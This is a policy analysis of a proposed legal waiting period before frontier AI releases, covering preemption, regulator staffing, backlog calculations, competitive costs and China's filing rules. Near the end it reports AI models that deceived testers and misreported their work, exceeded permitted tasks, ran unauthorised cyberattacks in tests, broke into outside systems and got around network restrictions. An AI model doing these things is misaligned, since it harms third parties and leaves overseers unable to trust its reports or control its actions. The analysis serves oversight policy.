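The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft largely left deployment and consumer uses to the states, but questions where development ends and deployment begins. A waiting period is hard to classify because it delays deployment but binds the developer and usually depends on tests done during development. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it to challenge state laws in court.

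The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, replaced the temporary freeze with a narrower ban that has no end date. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

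The bill would probably prevent most useful versions of a waiting period, although it does not mention them. A notice containing safety test results would fall under transparency. The audit provision covers any requirement related to reducing catastrophic risk that makes a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" release. A state could argue that a 30-day delay with no safety information to file and no approval to obtain falls outside all three areas, but officials would then have nothing to examine during the wait.

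Even without an express bar, a developer could use the argument that three justices accepted in *MITE*. The FRONTIER Act would let developers publish their reports on launch day, so a state waiting period would arguably obstruct Congress's choice. A court might disagree, since the argument did not win a majority in *MITE*.

The bill would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules on government purchasing, so California could still forbid its agencies to use a model until 30 days after release. A state attorney general could also still seek an injunction under an older, generally applicable law, as California's attorney general has done against OpenAI, because the bill's exclusivity clause for emergency orders binds only federal officials.

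In November, Trahan proposed reversing the effect on stricter states. Her revised summary calls for "floor preemption", which would displace only state laws less protective than the federal one. A state waiting period would then be much more likely to survive, though a developer might argue that the delay made people less safe by keeping a useful model from cyber defenders. Trahan has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

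The industry wants one national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumes rather than measures. Its count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 is better evidence of a patchwork of state rules, but most states have no frontier AI law, and the three states with such laws have copied much from one another.

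As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state frontier laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that all three speakers at a debate on 1 December doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year. One speaker, Fiefia, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session.

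## Whether regulators could review notices in time

A waiting period, even if upheld in court, will achieve little if nobody examines the models during it. Testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and test questions written in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute employs the most testers of the bodies compared here, but it has no legal power over a release.

### Staff, money and powers

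The obvious American candidate to review notices is CAISI, which had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP adds half of a $10 million government loan to that sum and puts CAISI's funds at about $15 million. IFP also estimates that each technical post costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power.

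IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a basic programme of evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns it. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said in July that the real need was closer to $100 million.

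CAISI also has trouble keeping its leaders. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that CAISI had no permanent director. The director hired in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or at the AI companies has to act on CAISI's findings. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before Anthropic took it offline in June, but the results apparently had little influence on the export-control order.

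The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers, but its safety unit is only about as big as the staff CAISI could afford. The office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission had aimed for 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025 (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer for question E-001868/25*).

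Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office's safety and compliance units employed a combined 71 people shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027. That would bring the two units to about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

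The state offices are less prepared to review notices in time. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to test a model, and Ziosi and colleagues say the state will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity. New York's new office will not start receiving reports until January 2027. Neither office was set up to examine a model against a deadline. The only official cost estimate for a state body that would do so was tens of millions of dollars a year, for the commission proposed in California's failed ballot measure.

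Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before release. Its parent department, DSIT, had planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, £240 million in total. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

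The difference in resources may have affected what the two bodies found. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's published account of Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

### How many notices to expect

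CAISI had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if it began when it signed its first testing agreements in August 2024. But it chose which models to test and how thoroughly, and an office with a statutory review period could not make those choices.

The number of notices would depend heavily on the compute threshold. The forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 averages 1.4 to 4.3 a month over the six years from 2023. The monthly figure for 2028 would be higher than this average because more large models are arriving each year.

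The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that up to 15 companies might exceed its reporting thresholds, including the one set at 10^26 FLOP. If each of the 15 released two new models a year, the regulator would receive an average of 2.5 notices a month.

That figure could be several times higher if updates counted as new models. Substantial modifications in effect do count as new models in California and Illinois, but not under the EU's guidelines. If each of the 15 companies also made four such modifications a year, notices would triple to 7.5 a month. The definition of a substantial modification could therefore affect the regulator's workload more than the number of companies does.

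Reviewing notices would also compete with CAISI's other work. According to NIST, CAISI has 17 assigned tasks, including research on AI security and analysis of global competition. It also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### How long an evaluation takes

Company, government and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which is the best public indication of the effort a review involves. A team of six working 40-hour weeks would need just over eight weeks to put in 2,000 hours.

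Testers spend much of their time finding out what a model can do at its best. A model's results depend on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. IFP explains that testers have to experiment with different setups and then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

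Agents are even harder to test because they can reach a correct result by a dangerous method. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier tests of an agent booking a flight would check only whether it had made the right booking. Testers need to examine every step to see whether the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and no standard process for this exists yet. Outside evaluators also depend on the developers, who can limit their access or stop using them.

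A regulator would have to start writing its tests before a notice arrived. CAISI and the company Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025 and published their first benchmark, or standardised test, 20 months later, in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. The best of the roughly 30 models tested got about 67% right. The questions must stay secret, because models trained on them would score well without being more capable.

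The benchmark also shows why testers need human comparisons. It was meant to study "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows, but a model's score on a set of questions is only indirect evidence of uplift. Measuring it directly would mean comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't, and recruiting them could use up much of a 30-day window.

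IFP expects tests to stay in use for many years once built, so that staff can move from writing tests to running them. That seems optimistic, because a test stops distinguishing between models once the best ones score near the maximum.

### When a backlog grows

If an office with k teams receives n notices each month, and each notice takes one team t months to review, the office's load is n × t / k. If the load is above 1, notices arrive faster than the teams can review them and the backlog grows.

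Suppose a regulator about the size of CAISI has 30 testers in five teams of six, and each team reviews one model at a time for the whole window. The team sizes are illustrative, and the two arrival rates are those calculated above for models over 10^26 FLOP.

| Length of window and review | Load with 2.5 notices a month | Load with 7.5 notices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 30 days | 0.50 | 1.50 |
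| 90 days | 1.50 | 4.50 |

With a 30-day window, the office could comfortably review all new models, but not all their substantial updates as well. With a 90-day window, it would fall behind on new models alone, by 10 a year. The 14-day window looks easy only because each review is so short. Two weeks of one team's time is 480 working hours, just under a quarter of 2,000 hours, the least that "thousands of hours" could mean.

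A longer window causes this problem only if the office uses all of it for testing. If each review still took one month, a 90-day window would leave the loads at 0.5 and 1.5, but a notice could wait up to 60 days for a free team and still get a full review.

That slack would be useful because launches cluster. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Suppose each model had needed a 30-day review by one team, each developer had filed exactly 30 days before release, and the regulator had only two teams. Both teams would have been busy when OpenAI filed on 27 May. The first would have become free on 9 June, leaving 17 days for the 30-day review of GPT-5.6. An office can therefore miss deadlines even if its annual load is well below 1.

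More staff would solve much of the problem. If 7.5 notices arrived each month and each took a team one month to review, the regulator would need ten teams of six testers to keep its load at 0.75. At IFP's cost per post, those 60 testers would cost $21 million a year, which is more than CAISI's whole budget but less than the White House has requested for it. With 90-day reviews, the regulator would need 30 teams, at $63 million a year. Neither figure includes the cost of computing power. Britain's institute already has enough technical staff to form about 16 teams of six. If they did nothing else, its load would be about 0.5 with one-month reviews.

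### Who bears the shortage

In the overloaded case, the regulator receives 7.5 notices a month and has five teams that each take 30 days to review one, so it can finish only five reviews a month. If developers may release a model when the regulator hasn't responded within 30 days, 2.5 models a month, or 30 a year, will reach the market without a review. Their developers are delayed by only 30 days, while the public is exposed to any risks the reviews would have found.

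If developers cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, the same 30 models are still waiting for review at the end of the year. A developer that files then will wait about six months for a team to begin, even if its model is harmless. The shortage of review teams therefore delays developers and their customers, including any hospital or bank that wanted the model for its own defence.

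The default would probably also affect when companies file. Under an objection window, a developer that feared scrutiny could file just after several rivals, when review teams were busiest. Under an approval regime, developers would want to file early, perhaps before finishing their models, to hold a place in the queue. The sample clause for a federal law lets officials stop the clock once by sending questions, and an overloaded agency might do so merely to gain time.

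Under an objection window, an office that cannot review every model could skip minor updates and concentrate on the models that worried it most. Under an approval regime, it would have to formally clear even minor updates before anyone could use them, unless lawmakers exempted them in the statute.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Fees are the easiest remedy to calculate. If fees on 90 notices a year covered the $21 million cost of ten teams, developers would pay about $233,000 per notice. A training run at the EU's threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so the fee would hardly deter a frontier developer. Developers would also have less influence over a regulator funded by mandatory fees than over an auditor they hire, because they could not take their business elsewhere.

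But fees would not guarantee enough testers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. He wants to bring them into government for limited tours of duty. The AI Office has also struggled to hire. When it had just over 125 staff, it was still looking for a head of its safety unit, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

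Licensed outside testers would let the regulator use people it cannot hire. If a regulator with five teams needed only a tenth of a team-month to check each outside report, rather than a full team-month to review each notice itself, 7.5 notices a month would take up 15% of its capacity instead of 150%. Officials would need to repeat some of the tests to know whether the outside testers' work was good, which would reduce the saving.

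The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for the existing voluntary reviews. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. According to the paper, the time and resources needed to add an assessor would be manageable. But a centre that already works on military AI may have few people to spare.

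Outside testing can also cause accidents. Nolan reports that in 2026 a Meta model gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation because Irregular, an outside company, had misconfigured the test. The model then broke into another company's systems. A licence should therefore cover both how well testers measure a model and how they contain it.

Triage by capability would probably save the most time. Suppose a quick screen takes a tenth of a team-month, and one model in five then gets a full month's review. With 7.5 notices a month and five teams, the load falls from 1.5 times the teams' capacity to 0.45. Even if the full review took three months, the load would be 1.05, slightly over capacity. But the screen could clear a model that needed a full review. A chemistry benchmark would not detect hacking ability, and the government's classified benchmark covers only cyber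 capabilities, so the screen would need several tests and occasional full reviews of models that had passed.

Embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies as Amodei proposes, could do much of the review before a notice arrived. By the time training ended, they would know the model's scaffolding and its earlier failures. But placing three evaluators at each of ten companies would take all 30 testers in this example, and they would have to stay there between launches. A regulator could fill these posts from outside organisations. It would still need its own staff to check the evaluators' findings, and a law that stopped companies from removing evaluators who reported problems.

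## What a delay would cost and what it would buy

Even a regulator with enough testers to meet its deadlines would delay the harmless models it reviewed. Opponents of mandatory review argue that the public would miss out on those models' benefits during the review, and that companies and countries that waited would fall behind those that did not.

### The case against a wait

Amodei favours regulation, but he also explains well what people could lose if AI develops more slowly. He began his career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and he expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine, science and poverty reduction. If a model due on 1 September could help researchers find a new drug, a 30-day wait would delay that help until 1 October. A regulator might easily overlook the patients affected, because nobody could identify them.

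The Cato Institute argues that rules imposed before any harm has occurred tend to be too prescriptive and to hold back innovation. It accepts that early monitoring can catch flaws in time, as long as the company chooses its own auditor, so it mainly objects to officials making the judgement. In Freedom Bunker, the AI entrepreneur Le Pogam makes a related criticism of Amodei's outline for legislation, calling the regulator its single point of failure. If every release has to pass through one office, that office's mistakes affect the whole industry. The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June lends this some support, since officials never publicly explained which standard the company had failed to meet.

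Le Pogam also worries that large companies would shape the rules in their own favour. A high compute threshold would spare most small firms, but the wait could be harder on a newcomer that crossed it. An established developer can sell its older models for another month, while a company launching its first large model may have nothing else to sell. Voluntary rules can favour incumbents too. Cato complains that smaller companies had no say when six large ones agreed the Joint Commitment of September 2026.

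Concerns about competitiveness have probably changed at least one federal text. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump pulled an earlier version of his June order "amid concerns that it could hinder U.S. competitiveness in AI". The version he signed shortened the government's early access and disclaimed any mandatory preclearance. The law firm reads that disclaimer as reflecting the administration's emphasis on competitiveness. The article does not show that these concerns caused each change, but they are the best-documented explanation.

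### How much capability a month is worth

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which counted from April 2024, was about 15 points a year. For scale, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months later, scores 158.

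If the best available model improves by r points a year and every release comes d days late, the public's best model will be r × d / 365 points weaker than it would be without the delay. With r = 14 and a 30-day wait, the difference is 14 × 30 / 365, or about 1.2 points. After five years of 30-day waits, the public would still be only 30 days behind, as long as the waits did not also slow research.

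Three other intervals help to show how long a month is in this industry:

- A model typically holds the top position on the index for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives this as the median and adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024.
- The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, Epoch AI finds.
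- American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and rarely more than a few months apart from one another. These are Amodei's estimates, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

| Length of wait | Index points lost | Share of a typical seven-week lead | Share of the four-month open-weight lag | Share of a 6–12 month lead over China |
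|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 61% | 25% | 8–16% |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 122% | 49% | 16–33% |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 184% | 74% | 25–49% |

A 30-day wait seems to cause users little harm. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 155 to 166, so the index could not reliably detect a 1.2-point difference between two models. But a developer could lose more than half of the time it would have had the best model on the market.

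Progress varies around these averages. Open-weight models trail the frontier by eight points on the index. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take nearly seven months to gain that much, but the measured lag is only four months. One likely reason is that progress comes in jumps. A 30-day wait would keep more than 1.2 points of progress from the public if it delayed a large jump, but almost none if it delayed a minor update.

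Each day of waiting would also delay more progress if AI improved faster. WPXI reports that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Epoch's index measures something different, but if it also began to rise twice as fast, a 30-day wait would delay 2.3 points of progress, as much as a 60-day wait does now.

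The cost in revenue depends on how much more customers would pay for the new model than for the old one. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue whose new model would raise sales by a tenth would forgo about $164 million in sales during a 30-day wait and about $493 million during a 90-day wait. These figures are illustrative and assume that no customer leaves for a competitor during the wait.

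### A hold on one company and a hold on all

That assumption is much safer if competitors have to wait too. Suppose the developer in the example plans to release its model on 1 September and a rival plans to release a better one on 20 September. If both must wait 30 days, the models come out on 1 October and 20 October, and the first developer keeps its 19-day lead. If only the first developer has to wait, its model comes out 11 days after the rival's and never leads.

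Anthropic acted alone when it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In its IPO filing, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Its latest delay moved the training of its next model from November to January, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports.

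Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the blog Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The blog also complains that no outsider can check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date. A waiting period set by law could be checked, because a regulator would record when the notice arrived and anyone could see when the model came out.

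Companies could in theory agree among themselves to wait. In his September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He was presumably referring to antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree to delay their products. A statute would remove that risk and also bind companies that refused to join.

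Even a general rule would not treat every company alike. A developer would wait longer than its rivals if officials paused its review to ask questions, or if its notice arrived when the review teams were busy. A developer just below the compute threshold would not wait at all. The rule would also be hard to apply to a foreign company that published its weights abroad, and Americans and Europeans could still download them. These exceptions matter more as the wait gets longer. An open-weight developer four months behind would be three months behind when the held model came out after a 30-day wait, but only one month behind after a 90-day wait.

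### The China argument

Many opponents of delay are more worried about China than about competition between American companies. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei shares part of this concern, and rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic argues in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI.

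Estimates of the American lead differ, but most exceed 90 days. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap may have changed since then. Kyle Chan put the lag at "several months or more" in written testimony to a House committee. In Epoch's narrowest case, a 90-day wait would use up three of the four months, which would be uncomfortable, but a 30-day wait would leave a lead of about three months. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he rates its lead even more highly than Amodei does.

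These comparisons overstate the danger because they treat a delay in release as a delay in development. During a 30-day wait, the developer can continue its research, and the American government can use the model if the developer agrees. China could gain ground in the spread of AI through the economy, because American businesses would get each model a month later. But a wait might also slow some Chinese developers if they train their models on the answers of American ones, as Anthropic has alleged, because they cannot start copying a model until they have access to it.

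### China's own filing before launch

China also makes its companies wait. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which include most general chatbots. The company tests its own model and applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials there examine the application and can test the model themselves before sending the application to the national office.

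A technical standard published in February 2024 shows what the review is for. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of others' rights. The company must inspect at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions, so a company cannot pass by making it refuse everything. The standard concentrates on what a chatbot may tell the public and contains nothing comparable to the tests of hacking ability that American and British officials run on frontier models.

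Waits of several months have been common in China's model reviews. Separate rules on filing algorithms give officials 30 working days from a complete application, but the model review has no equally clear deadline. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and could not open it to the general public until 31 August, 168 days later. This was unusual because the government was still writing the rules for most of that time. By the end of March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had recorded 346 completed filings. Many apps built on a model that has already passed need only a simpler local registration.

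China calls its chatbot rule a filing requirement rather than a licence, but in practice it works much like an approval regime, because a company cannot safely launch its chatbot if its application goes unanswered. Chinese developers therefore already face a stricter rule at home than the 30-day window in Representative Gottheimer's bill.

China's waiting period does not show that a wait is harmless, because the Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt development and internal use, and a Chinese company can serve customers abroad without completing the filing. The filing also does not explain why China trails the United States, since Anthropic attributes much of the American lead to better access to computing power. But China's rules undermine the claim that the United States would be alone in delaying its companies' products. They are a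 weaker response to the fear that a delay would slow training, because China's filing does not slow training.

### What testing found in GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence that a check before release can find something important is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

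The model was also better than its predecessor in some ways. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it overcome obstacles. A customer trying the model for an hour might have noticed only that it finished more of its work. According to The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, the problems appeared when OpenAI compared the model with the previous version and it did worse in two safety evaluations, which the company has not named.

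OpenAI found these problems and shelved the model, though no law required it to wait. Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly cite this as a success, but The Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model over safety concerns. A statutory wait would matter more for a company that found similar problems and wanted to launch anyway.

Even then, officials might have been unable to stop the launch. The sample clause for a federal law would require them to show a serious risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. Evidence that a model misreports its work and exceeds its instructions would not be enough on its own. Officials could have used the wait to question the company and warn customers, but the company could then have released the model.

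A test of the earlier GPT-6 Astra shows that outsiders can also find such behaviour before release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cybersecurity scenarios, and the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still released it. The institute had tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that it might have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the result did not prove that the public version was too dangerous to release. A regulator with 30 days to decide would often have to rely on evidence like this.

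A wait can also give a developer time to fix the problems it finds. Anthropic is using its own six-week delay, which comes before training starts, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has already found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A month's wait at the end of development would leave much less room for such changes, because the developer would already have trained the model and would probably be working on the next one.

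For the same reason, a release window would not deliver the larger benefit Amodei hopes to get from a slowdown. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A 30-day window would delay public access to each model by 30 days, but the developer could still reach those capabilities internally on the same date.

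### Harm before any release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was still testing them, so a rule that only delayed release could not have prevented the attack. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI has since disclosed other cases, including a model's access to an Australian health system database.

A release window could even add to this risk if it led to more testing, since official tests can also affect outsiders, as the British institute's did that month. A window could still be useful despite the Hugging Face attack, because far more people can misuse a model once the public has it. A company's own tests involve limited staff and machines, and the company can shut them down, as OpenAI did with a later training run after an agent got around its network restrictions. But the attack shows that a law covering only release would miss an important part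 of the danger.

### Starting the clock earlier

Supporters of a wait can respond by tying it to internal deployment, though this could mean two quite different rules.

Under the milder rule, the clock for the public release would start when the company's staff began using the model, so the official review would overlap with the company's preparations. If the window lasts w days and the company would have taken g days anyway between internal deployment and release, the law adds w − g days, or none if g is longer. In the example, staff start using the model on 1 July and the public launch is planned for 1 September, 62 days later. A window of 30 or 60 days would not delay the launch, and a 90-day window would delay it by 28 days, to 29 September.

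Starting the waiting period when training ends would remove much of the delay for companies that test their models for a long time before selling them. A company that normally launched a week after training would still face a delay of 23 days under a 30-day window, but its models would also be the ones that most needed a second look. The drawback is that officials would begin with an unfinished product. The developer may not yet have built its safeguards or run its main tests, so it would need to send the results later, and officials would need time to read them before the window ended.

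The milder rule would save time, but it would not prevent harm during internal use. To prevent that harm, lawmakers would need the stricter rule, which would bar the company's staff from using the model until someone had assessed it. Amodei's outline is close to the stricter rule. Mathur reports that it would require companies to assess risks before they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.

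Even the stricter rule might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, depending on how it treated testing. New York's original RAISE Act, for example, exempted evaluation, which OpenAI was doing. Without such an exemption, the rule would block tests whose results officials need. A duty to secure the test environment before testing, with an outside check before the most dangerous tests, would address the problem more directly than a fixed waiting period.

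### Covering fewer models

Lawmakers could also reduce the burden of a waiting period by making fewer models wait. Suppose every model above the compute threshold went through a three-day screen, and only the one in five that showed dangerous capabilities had to wait the full 30 days. The average delay would fall from 30 days to 8.4. That average would somewhat understate the burden, because the models that advanced the frontier would be the most likely to fail the screen. The public would often still wait a month for the best new model.

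A narrow trigger works only if the screen tests for the right problems. GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults were deception and a tendency to exceed its instructions, and a screen for biological and cyber capabilities might not have detected either. Adding more tests would catch more problems but would also delay more models, which would bring back some of the burden that lawmakers were trying to avoid.

Another option is to impose the wait only on models whose weights developers plan to publish, since withdrawing those models after release would not work. Most of the leading American models could then still launch on time. But open-weight models are usually not the first to reach a dangerous capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. By the time an open-weight model had to wait, customers would probably have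 been using closed models with similar abilities for months, and officials would have had that time to study what such models can do.

Closed models with new and dangerous capabilities would need a waiting period for a different reason, to give hospitals, power companies and other defenders a head start like the one Trump's voluntary framework already aims to provide. The wait would help little if it also applied to those defenders, so lawmakers would have to exempt them.
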